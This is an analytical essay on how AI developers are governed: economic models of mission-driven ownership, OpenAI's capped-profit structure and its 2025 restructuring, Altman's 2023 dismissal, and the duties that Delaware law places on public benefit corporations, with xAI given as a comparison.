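They apply the same reasoning to two towns or firms beside a lake, each of which can affect the water. The one that suffers most from dirty water should own the lake or have authority over it. By analogy, the public should have authority over the safety of AI because it has the most to lose, even though investors and engineers supply almost everything needed to build AI.

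Several of the model's extensions weaken that conclusion. Building AI also produces profit, which only the owner receives. Besley and Ghatak find that the investor should be the owner if this private part is important enough. Even a company that doesn't care about the public benefit should be the owner if its investment is sufficiently more important than the other side's. They cite the World Bank's 1997 *World Development Report*, according to which governments usually prefer charities for social services and commercial contractors for roads, ports and water supply, where cost is the main concern. Frontier AI has features of both, since it needs enormous spending on computers and care that is hard to measure.

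When two sides share control, so that the project can't go ahead unless both agree, the side that cares less invests more than it would if either side were the sole owner, because the other side has lost its bargaining advantage, while the side that cares more invests less. Besley and Ghatak conclude that joint ownership can be best when the side that cares less has the more important skills, which may describe a developer whose investors and engineers share control with a trust.

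The rule that the more caring side should be the owner can also fail when the two sides disagree about aims, for example when one wants a religious school and the other a secular one. An owner who cares too much can also do harm by providing more of the good than society wants, as trustees would if they delayed every useful medical application of AI to avoid a very small risk.

The model also assumes that nobody who leaves can take part of their work with them and use it elsewhere. But AI researchers often take their knowledge to a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. An owner who cares about safety therefore has less power over them than the charity has over the government.

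Ownership must also be hard to transfer. The charity gets 3 if it bargains as owner, but it would get 5 if it handed the improved school over and let the government run it for free. If the government expects this, it won't invest. Besley and Ghatak therefore assume that the original owner can commit to keeping control. The same problem would arise if investors could persuade a foundation or trust to give up its powers.

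The public cannot own a company as one person can, so a foundation or trust has to act for it. The model identifies who should be in control if everyone's concern is known, but it gives no way to find trustees whose concern is real.

### A manager who is free to choose

Besley and Ghatak's *Profit with purpose* (2017) compares a for-profit firm, a nonprofit and a social enterprise, meaning a firm with a flexible mission whose manager may trade profit against a social purpose. The theory centres on the choice of manager, whose judgement matters because nobody can measure the social benefit well enough to pay her for it. The founders instead try to select someone who already cares about it.

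A hypothetical example shows when this works. A developer can release a product that would earn 100 and is equally likely to do harm worth 10 or 400. Only the manager can tell which. The right decision is to release it in the mild case and hold it back in the severe one.

A manager following a strict profit rule always releases the product, which brings in 100 and does average harm of 205, so society loses 105. A manager following a strict safety rule never releases a product that does harm, which produces 0. A manager who decides correctly each time produces a gain of 90 in half the cases and nothing in the other half, or 45 on average, which is better than either rule.

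Whether she decides correctly depends on her share of the profit and her concern for others. Suppose she keeps a tenth of the profit, so a release is worth 10 to her, and she weighs harm at *w* times its size. She then compares 10 with 10*w* in the mild case and with 400*w* in the severe one. She releases in the mild case only if *w* is below 1 and holds back in the severe case only if *w* is above 0.025, so she decides correctly in both when *w* is between 0.025 and 1. If she keeps the whole profit, a release is worth 100 to her, and the range becomes 0.25 to 10.

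| Manager's weight on harm (*w*) | Decision with a tenth of the profit | Decision with the whole profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Releases in both cases | Releases in both cases |
| 0.1 | Right in both cases | Releases in both cases |
| 0.5 | Right in both cases | Right in both cases |
| 5 | Holds back in both cases | Right in both cases |

With a small stake, even slight concern for outsiders is enough to stop a manager in the severe case, but the same manager becomes dangerous when her stake grows. A manager who gives harm far more weight than its actual size warrants needs a large stake, or she will block useful products. The ratio of a manager's concern to her share of the profit has to lie between 0.25 and 10 here. The founders can change the ratio by choosing a different manager or changing her share.

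A manager's freedom to choose is useful only if the cases differ and she can tell them apart. If harm were always 10, the profit rule would always be right, and if it were always 400, the safety rule would be. If she couldn't distinguish the two cases, the best decision would be to hold back, because the average harm is 205, and a fixed rule would do that without relying on her character. The people who build an AI model may be unable to predict what it will do once millions of people use it. For that kind of danger, a rule requiring them to wait for more evidence may work better than a well-chosen manager.

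The founders might also choose the wrong manager. A manager who always releases produces −105 instead of 45, so the flexible form is better than the safety rule only if the chance of picking such a manager is below 30%. If the severe harm is 4,000 instead of 400, the chance must be below about 2.3%. A founder who can't be about 98% sure of her choice should then prefer the rule, even though larger harm also makes selection easier, since a manager with a tenth of the profit would hold back at any *w* above 0.0025.

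The evidence that selection can work comes mainly from the laboratory. *Profit with Purpose* (2013), an earlier version of the article, tested the main trade-offs in an experiment and used the results to work out when social enterprises would appear in a market. It estimated their gains at around 10%. Such experiments can show how people weigh small sums against a good cause, but not how an executive will decide when her shares are worth billions of dollars.

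### What a hybrid needs

A hybrid can limit decision-makers' profit, or it can give someone else the power to stop them. The prison example from the first section shows how different the results can be.

Suppose a rule halves everything a prison contractor earns from savings and improvements, and nobody reviews his decisions. He makes fewer harmful cuts, but he also loses half his financial incentive to improve the prison. Now suppose he keeps his full earnings, but a guardian with no share in them reviews every cut and makes him pay for any damage it does.

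| Arrangement | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improvements | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Irreplaceable public manager | 0.64 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Contractor with half the profit and no guardian | 1 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Contractor with full profit and a guardian | 1.78 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Best possible | 1.78 | 4 | 6.7 |

The contractor with a guardian cuts costs as far as society would want and improves the prison as much as any private owner. The contractor with half the profit does worse than either of the original two. That ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If cutting costs did almost twice as much damage (0.9 per unit of effort instead of 0.5), halving the contractor's profit would be better than letting the contractor keep all of it, by 3.85 to 3.4. A crude limit on profit can help where harmful cuts are the main danger, but it always reduces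 the incentive to improve.

For an AI developer, the better arrangement requires a guardian who learns about decisions before they take effect and understands them. If executives shorten a model's safety tests by two weeks, a trustee who reads a quarterly summary will probably hear about it after the release. The guardian also needs enough independence to refuse, and must be unable to hand over control in exchange for new investment. She should care strongly about outsiders, but not so strongly that she would refuse every product that carries any risk.

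Rivals limit what even a good guardian can do. If another developer would release the same dangerous product a month later, holding it back prevents only a month of harm, and a careful manager may reasonably decide to release it. Restraint prevents much more harm if regulators hold rivals to the same standard, or if the company's product is well ahead of theirs.

If a hybrid's limits apply to the wrong people, the company pays more for capital than an ordinary competitor and is no more careful. A cap on investors' returns makes money harder to raise, but it does little for safety if the executives who decide on releases hold enough stock to want quick ones. A guardian who can only replace directors may never dare to do so if the company's staff would follow a dismissed chief executive to a rival.

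## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025 OpenAI had both kinds of safeguard: a limit on what investors could earn and a nonprofit with the power to overrule them. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had removed the limit. The nonprofit still had control, but only because OpenAI had withdrawn its plan to end that control.

### Why a nonprofit created a company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Backers including the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business pledged $1 billion. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the founders chose this form partly to develop AI without a duty to maximise profit.

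OpenAI later decided that donations would not pay for its research. In March 2019 it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and skilled staff. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2019, its annual return to the tax authority, gives the same reason. TechCrunch took the announcement as an admission that a nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much money.

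OpenAI also needed a way to attract researchers. The legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups usually pay lower salaries than established companies and make up the difference with shares. A nonprofit has no shares to give. Employees who moved to the new company received a stake in its profits, and OpenAI capped the value of those stakes too.

### Who had control and who got the money

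OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money for a share of the profit. The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, so the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business. OpenAI later replaced the partnership with a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, but the same chain of control remained in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025).

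A holding company held the profit rights of the nonprofit, the staff and most investors, while Microsoft held its rights directly. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to their caps, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit thus had the residual claim on profits as well as residual control, although that claim might not pay anything for decades.

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company at once. When the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI told investors in its documents that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire investment, and advised them on its website to invest "in the spirit of a donation".

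Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. The arrangement excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft but was not obliged to. The exclusion may have been weaker than it seemed, because TechRepublic reports that the two companies may have agreed to count a product as AGI under their contract once it generated $100 billion in profits.

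### What tax law allows a charity to do

As a charity, the nonprofit was exempt from federal income tax. In return it had to work for a purpose such as science or education and obey the nondistribution constraint. A charity may own a business, but it generally pays tax on income from a business unrelated to its purpose. Since 1969 federal law has barred most private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, from owning more than a fifth of a business. That limit did not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit because it was a public charity.

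A charity could also lose its tax exemption by entering a partnership with investors who ran the business for profit, because a partnership pays no income tax itself and the Internal Revenue Service treats its activities as those of the partners. In 1998 the agency illustrated the limit with two hypothetical charities, each of which had put a hospital into a joint company with a commercial partner. One charity chose most of the joint board, under an agreement that put the community's health ahead of the owners' profit, and it kept its exemption. The other chose only half the board, had no such agreement and lost its exemption.

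OpenAI's partnership agreement was of the safer type. *Amoral Drift* quotes OpenAI's tax return for 2021, which described a duty "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". The charity's tax exemption could depend on this clause and on the nonprofit's control.

They gave outsiders very little to enforce, however. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, usually only the directors and the state's attorney general, not donors, can sue over a breach of a nonprofit's purpose. The clause also left the directors to decide what the mission required, and they could disagree in good faith.

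### How high the caps were

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Those investors included a charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure limited profits in name only.

OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. A forum comment, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Microsoft's terms are less certain. Weiss repeats a press rumour that Microsoft's first $1 billion had a cap of 20 times, which would allow a return of up to $20 billion. *Amoral Drift* applies the 100-times cap to all $13 billion that Microsoft invested, which would allow up to $1.3 trillion. The lower multiple is more plausible,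 because Microsoft was not in the first round and OpenAI had said that later investors would get less.

The caps may also have changed over time. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2023 article in *The Economist* about a rule change that would let the cap rise. The post also suggests that early investors had already reached their cap, since OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019 and was valued at $300 billion in 2025. That comparison probably overstates their gains, because OpenAI sold stakes to many new investors between those dates, and each sale normally reduces the earlier investors' share of the company.

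Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old cap went up to only about $272 billion. If that is the total for everyone with a cap, and OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $728 billion. The cap might have produced nothing for the nonprofit for years and then become its most valuable asset.

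### What a cap changes

Suppose a first-round investor has put $10 million into OpenAI, which has to choose between two strategies. The cautious strategy will certainly return 90 times her money. The gamble has a 40% chance of returning 300 times her money and otherwise returns nothing.

An investor might choose between a cautious strategy that is sure to return 90 times her money and a gamble with a 40% chance of returning 300 times her money and a 60% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the gamble returns 120 times her money on average, so she prefers it. A 100-times cap cuts the 300-times return to 100 and the gamble's average to 40, so she prefers the cautious strategy.

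The cap doesn't affect an investor's choice between a certain return of 30 times her money and a 40% chance of 90 times. With or without the cap, the gamble returns 36 times her money on average, and she prefers it.

| Strategy | Average return without a cap | Average return with a 100-times cap |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 90 times | 90 | 90 |
| A 40% chance of 300 times | 120 | 40 |
| A sure 30 times | 30 | 30 |
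| A 40% chance of 90 times | 36 | 36 |

The cap therefore changes an investor's preference only when a strategy could take her near or past the limit. When every strategy would take her past it, she has no financial reason to prefer any of them. A lower cap affects choices much earlier in a company's life. An investor whose return is capped at 6 times her investment would take a sure 5 times over a 40% chance of 300 times.

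The nonprofit receives the money above the cap. If the gamble pays off, it gets the other 200 times the investor's stake, or $2 billion, so the gamble is worth $800 million to it on average, while the cautious strategy earns it nothing. The cap has moved the financial temptation from the investor to the nonprofit, whose directors make the final decision. They can't keep the money, but they may have very good causes to spend it on.

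Weiss adds that an investor who is cautious about money may not be cautious about safety. In his example, a start-up is worth $100 million and two investors each own half. Its managers want to add a safety feature that is good for the public. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. One investor has no cap on his returns, so he gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. Whether the other investor supports it depends on his cap.

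| Cap on the investor's payout | Payout if the value rises | Payout if the value falls | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | +$2.5 million |

With a cap of $50 million, he has nothing to gain from the feature and something to lose, so he opposes it unless he cares enough about the public. With a cap of $5 million, he has no money at stake, so even slight concern for the public is enough for him to support it. This result depends on the feature also being good for the company. If a safety measure simply cost money, the uncapped investor would oppose it too, and a low cap could only help.

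Some investors also profit in ways that a cap does not limit. Technology companies often invest in start-ups to get early access to their products or to sell them computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. Microsoft could license OpenAI's technology and supply its servers regardless of the cap on Microsoft's direct returns. Individuals can also have outside interests. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion-energy firm Helion.

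### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and removed him as a director. Five days later, after staff threatened to resign and Microsoft offered them jobs, it reinstated him as chief executive.

The board had also faced pressure from Microsoft, which had announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and from investors, some of whom had considered valuing their holdings at zero. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left. In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new directors and that Microsoft had approved them.

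Outside investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares, but *Amoral Drift* reports that they were pulling out during the crisis. The sale went through after Altman returned, and in February 2024 it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were now worth about $2.8 million, which an employee might have lost if the company had collapsed.

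Microsoft's offer made it much less risky for OpenAI's employees to threaten to resign, because they could have continued similar work at a company with plenty of money and computers. OpenAI could not easily have replaced Microsoft. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

*Amoral Drift* calls such people and companies "superstakeholders" because they supply something a business cannot do without and also own a large claim on its future profits. The paper describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as only speculation. It suggests that a nonprofit board with no shareholders, far from daily work, may not have known how the staff and Microsoft would react.

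Weiss uses an example to show why even a well-informed board with good intentions might have given way. A start-up has a product whose value to society would be 10 higher with an extra safety feature. Its main investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless it releases the product now, without the feature. A guardian who cares only about society has to decide whether to release it or close the company, which is worth 0.

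| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | The guardian's decision under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing, as she would have anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last case she gives in because an imperfect product is better than none. She would resist only if she wanted to avoid risk no matter what she gave up. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem, because if they had refused to take Altman back, much of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft and continued building powerful AI there, outside the nonprofit's control.

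Weiss concludes that knowing who has votes is not enough to determine who is in control. He would also ask whose loss would hurt the company most. In November 2023 OpenAI could replace its directors much more easily than its staff, chief executive or supplier of computing power.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Investors required it to change its corporate structure and remove the profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes. Press accounts differed on the penalty for failing to do so. In some the money would turn into debt, and in others the investors could ask for it back. By the spring of 2025 investors in the two latest rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if the nonprofit did not give up control by certain dates, according to the forum post *Four predictions*.

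Either penalty made the old structure expensive to keep. Lenders can demand their money back from a company that disappoints them, which shareholders normally cannot, and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. Once OpenAI had accepted the money, its directors had to consider both the value of nonprofit control to the mission and whether the company could find billions of dollars to repay.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control but own a significant stake in a valuable company, and could spend the proceeds on charity. OpenAI argued that donations and capped investments could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

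Opponents doubted that the nonprofit would get a fair price. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which Altman immediately rejected. *Amoral Drift* notes that the bid might still raise the amount that the nonprofit should receive for its interest. Musk was not a neutral critic, since he owned a competing AI company and was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

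In April 2025, a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, used Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could take OpenAI to court, to stop the conversion. The signatories argued that OpenAI had adopted nonprofit control and the other safeguards in 2019 to keep its charitable mission ahead of its need for capital. They objected to losing nonprofit control, the independent majority on the board, the profit caps and the attorneys general's power to enforce the mission against the business.

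On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI withdrew the central part of its plan and said that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. The company would still become a PBC and remove the caps. In October 2025, the attorneys general raised no objection to the final version, which left the renamed OpenAI Foundation in control. The final version also gave every shareholder ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

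OpenAI said that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. There is some logic in this, because a cap matters most if a single company could collect much of the world's income, and competition makes that less likely.

The argument does less to explain why investors insisted on removing the cap. If competition kept everyone's returns below the cap, the cap would cost investors nothing. They made its removal a condition of billions of dollars in funding, which suggests that they thought they might reach it. Later investors seem to have had much lower caps than the first ones, so they could have reached theirs without OpenAI becoming dominant.

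### Whether the drift was avoidable

*Amoral Drift* argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will probably move towards maximising profit, whatever their founders intended. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term when writing about listed companies with many small shareholders.

Suppose a bidder offers $55 for shares worth $50 and will make the extra money by polluting a river. A woman who owns 100 of the company's million shares would gladly give up $5 a share to keep the river clean, so she would refuse the offer if she owned the whole company. But with 100 shares, refusing would cost her $500 and almost certainly wouldn't stop the takeover, so she sells, as do other shareholders who care about the river. Directors who expect this may pollute the river themselves to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

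OpenAI had no publicly traded shares for a bidder to buy, and its investors did not elect the board. The chapter argues that these protections guarded against the wrong people. Young companies have little cash and can rarely borrow, so they pay scarce engineers and suppliers with equity. An engineer on a fixed salary mainly wants a stable employer, but one with equity gains a lot if a risky project succeeds. By paying in equity, OpenAI gave a strong interest in profit to the people it most needed to keep.

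OpenAI's leaders say that frontier AI costs more than donors will give and that ordinary investors want ordinary returns, and the chapter makes the same points. But the leaders argue that a laboratory that can't afford to build advanced AI has no influence over how it develops, while the chapter treats each concession to investors as a step away from the original purpose. OpenAI's argument has force, but it could justify almost any concession, because there will always be another model to pay for.

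The paper considers better ways to pay people, such as awarding employees more shares if the company meets safety targets. But somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that employees receive after three years would do little to discourage work whose dangers appeared ten years later. A company could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. The cash would replace some of the equity in employees' pay, and anyone who pushed the company to abandon those goals would reduce the value of their own shares. The paper expresses doubt that enough investors would accept these terms, and concludes that the public should not rely on private arrangements if AI is seriously dangerous.

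The signatories of the open letter put more trust in formal rights, especially the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors and executives. Weiss is sceptical of this approach. He thinks careful contracts can do a great deal, and that even an ordinary corporation can give a guardian a veto over chosen decisions. But he calls structures like OpenAI's "fragile" because the people who provide money, computing power and talent can often get their way without formal rights. He also doubts that an outside guardian will always decide better. A guardian who understands society may be able to spot how a music recommender narrows people's tastes, but an engineer is more likely to see how an automated weapons system could escape control.

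Better drafting could not have solved the whole problem in 2023. A clause forbidding Microsoft to hire OpenAI's staff would have made their threat to leave less convincing, but other companies would have hired them, and agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break competition law. A second supplier of computing power might have helped more by making OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Stricter terms would also have made capital more expensive. Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company with such a guardian, and thinks only very sought-after start-ups can afford this. OpenAI was one of them in 2019, but its need for capital then grew so large that investors gained the stronger position.

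*Amoral Drift* came out before OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, and that change is the best evidence against the idea that drift is inevitable. OpenAI faced the same pressure to convert from investors, staff and costs, but the nonprofit kept control. The main difference from November 2023 was that two state officials could challenge the decision. Unlike the directors, they did not need OpenAI's employees or Microsoft's computers to do their jobs, but they did not preserve the profit cap.

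## What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

When OpenAI gave up its profit cap in October 2025, it became a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, as Anthropic has been since 2021. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets directors favour either the public or the stockholders, although the form's name suggests that the public comes first.

### A purpose without a limit on profit

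A company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such, including artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Google DeepMind has a very similar mission but belongs to an ordinary company, so no director has a PBC's legal duty to take that mission into account.

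A PBC may pay out all its profit, subject only to the rules that protect any company's creditors. It therefore lacks the nondistribution constraint that contract failure theory relies on. The founder of the nursery school would have as much reason to skimp on teachers in a PBC as in an ordinary company, unless her public promise made her more reluctant to cheat.

Delaware law does not allow a nonprofit corporation without stock to merge with a PBC, so a charity's directors cannot use a merger to turn it into a business whose stockholders take the profit.

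### The duty to balance

Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated benefit, but it does not set how much weight each gets. A board could therefore accept a large loss of profit for a small gain in safety, or a large loss of safety for a small gain in profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have less freedom. Dammann (2024) explains in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that, on the usual reading of the law, they can protect workers or the environment only as far as this serves the stockholders' wealth in the long run.

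PBC directors do not owe the balancing duty to anyone outside the company, so a person injured by its product cannot sue them for giving her interests too little weight. They satisfy their duty to stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Courts protect the ordinary decisions of other boards in much the same way.

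A disinterested director has no personal stake in the outcome, but owning the company's stock counts as a stake only if it would in an ordinary company. A director with $50 million of shares in an AI developer can therefore usually vote to release a model early without a legal conflict of interest. Yet in the earlier example of a manager who had to weigh profit against hidden harm, the size of her share determined whether she made the right choice.

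Directors of a PBC who fail to balance the interests will rarely have to pay damages if the company has excused them from liability for carelessness, as Delaware allows. Delaware does not let companies excuse bad faith or disloyalty, but a director's failure to balance the interests counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

### Reports and lawsuits

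At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and the people it affects. The statement must give the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company can make this assessment itself and need not publish the statement, although its charter or bylaws can require an outside assessor and publication.

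Many other states are stricter than Delaware. They require evaluation against an outside standard and annual public reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) notes that B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies with social aims and campaigned for these laws, thought Delaware's reporting rule too flexible.

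Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. According to a casebook on H2O, a library of free legal textbooks, ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

This rule affects the two AI developers very differently. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of its stock was worth about $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. Few holders could reach that alone. Anthropic is listed, so $2 million of stock is enough, roughly a millionth of the company on its first day of trading.

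### Two boards and one doubtful model

Suppose a publicly traded PBC, whose stated benefit is the safe development of AI, has a model ready to release that would earn $400 million in its first six months. In a few trials, testers saw it help plan an attack on a hospital's computers. They cannot tell how often this would happen in real use.

The directors read the test results, discuss them at two meetings and delay the release by six months. A fund with $5 million of stock sues. It owns enough stock to bring the case, but the fund will almost certainly lose, because the directors were informed, gained nothing personally from the delay and made a choice that many sensible people would make.

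The fund would probably lose against an ordinary company too, since the directors could argue that a disaster would hurt stockholders in the long run. The PBC form matters if the directors admit that the delay will never pay for itself. That admission would put an ordinary board in legal difficulty, but a PBC's board could answer that it had put safety first.

Suppose a different board reads the same results and releases the model at once because it wants the revenue. Another fund, which cares about safety and holds $5 million of stock, sues and has to pass the same test. It will almost certainly lose as well, because these directors were also informed, their shares do not make them conflicted, and some sensible people would release a model with a rare fault.

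It would have a much better chance if the directors had never looked at the test results, or if one of them owned a large stake in a customer waiting for the model. Even then, a court might not act until after the release.

If criminals use a public benefit corporation's AI model to attack a hospital, the patients cannot sue the directors for failing to balance their interests. They can sue the company for their injuries, as they could any other company, but they would have to show that it was legally responsible for what the criminals did.

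| Possible challenger | Board that delays | Board that releases |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder below the minimum | Cannot sue over the balance | Cannot sue over the balance |
| Stockholder above the minimum | Almost no chance | Almost no chance, unless the directors ignored the tests or had a conflict |
| Customer, employee or bystander | No claim under PBC law | No claim under PBC law, but an injured person may sue the company |
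| Holders of most votes for the board | Can replace the directors | Can replace the directors |

The law treats the two boards alike, but stockholders probably will not. They have more reason to remove the cautious directors, because the delay costs them money that the release would earn. The balancing duty protects those directors from lawsuits but not from removal. It therefore matters a great deal that a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

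### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a PBC by amending its charter. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the shares, but in July 2020 it cut the requirement to a simple majority, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. The majority is of all outstanding shares, and the change applies both to becoming a PBC and to ceasing to be one, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020).

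Under the old rule, stockholders with 35% of the votes could block a company from giving up its PBC status. Blocking the change now takes at least half of the votes. The directors still have some power over the decision, because under Delaware's general rules stockholders can vote on a charter amendment only after the directors propose it. A charter can also require a larger majority. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes three further changes to Delaware's corporation law, none of them to the PBC sections.

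A public benefit corporation (PBC) may not need a vote to abandon its social goals. Dammann warns that investor pressure can lead a PBC to drop those goals in practice while keeping the legal form, in a summary of his research titled *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

Elon Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, for about a year. State records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023) show that it formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), it became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It formally gave up that status in May 2024, but when it sued OpenAI in November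 2024 it described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it was still doing so in May 2025.

The starting date is less certain, because IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* refers to a filing in late November. The April date fits better with a July law lecture by Gadinis (2026), which puts xAI's time as a benefit corporation at about a year.

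Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI, then a Nevada benefit corporation, had to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and had to publish the results. Those duties ended when xAI gave up that status, which was meant to address the risks of running a company for profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk later testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had this problem.

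### What researchers have found

In July 2014 Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations that had formed by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii. All four states required public reports. Of the 123 companies, 23 had closed, merged or become inactive. Only eight of the other 100 had a report.

Murray had expected 30% to 60% to comply. He searched the websites of 76 companies and tried to contact the other 24. Of those, 22 did not reply and two admitted they had no report. Leaving out the 22 that did not reply would raise the rate only to about 10%. Most states had set no specific penalty for failing to report, and customers had no right to sue over it.

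These were young companies under new laws, and some may barely have been operating. One manager seemed to think that a business without revenue was exempt. Murray also believed that compliance was already rising, partly because he had discussed his results with people in the field. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence about a large developer with a legal department, but it does show that a reporting duty can achieve very little when nobody checks.

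Dammann studied larger companies, collecting 359 charters from all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded (excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses) and from ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. He looked for terms that would strengthen a PBC's commitment, since Delaware's standard rules do so little.

Some of the PBCs had several such terms, some had none, and most were in between. They differed just as much in other signs of commitment, such as who sat on the board and whether B Lab had certified them. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to have the stronger terms. Dammann suggests that some weak charters come from lawyers' inexperience, although companies that wanted a strong commitment may have picked the more experienced firms.

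Both studies measured paperwork and promises. Neither can establish whether becoming a PBC makes a company treat outsiders better than it otherwise would have.

### Is the form worth having?

Supporters see the PBC as a framework for reformed capitalism, while critics call it unworkable or a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021, *The Future or Fancy?*).

The best argument for the form is that it legally protects directors who already want to be careful, letting them put public goals ahead of profit without having to pretend that caution will make money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes the corporate law scholar Lawrence Cunningham, who calls the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with such goals and approves of OpenAI's use of it. The form is clear, but the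 2020 amendments and xAI's departure from it make its durability doubtful.

The form may also help in a takeover. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware company for cash must generally seek the best price. Delaware's balancing duty for PBCs has no exception for a sale, so their directors could plausibly choose a lower bid from a buyer they considered safer. But stockholders who wanted the higher price could elect new directors, and most mergers need stockholder approval.

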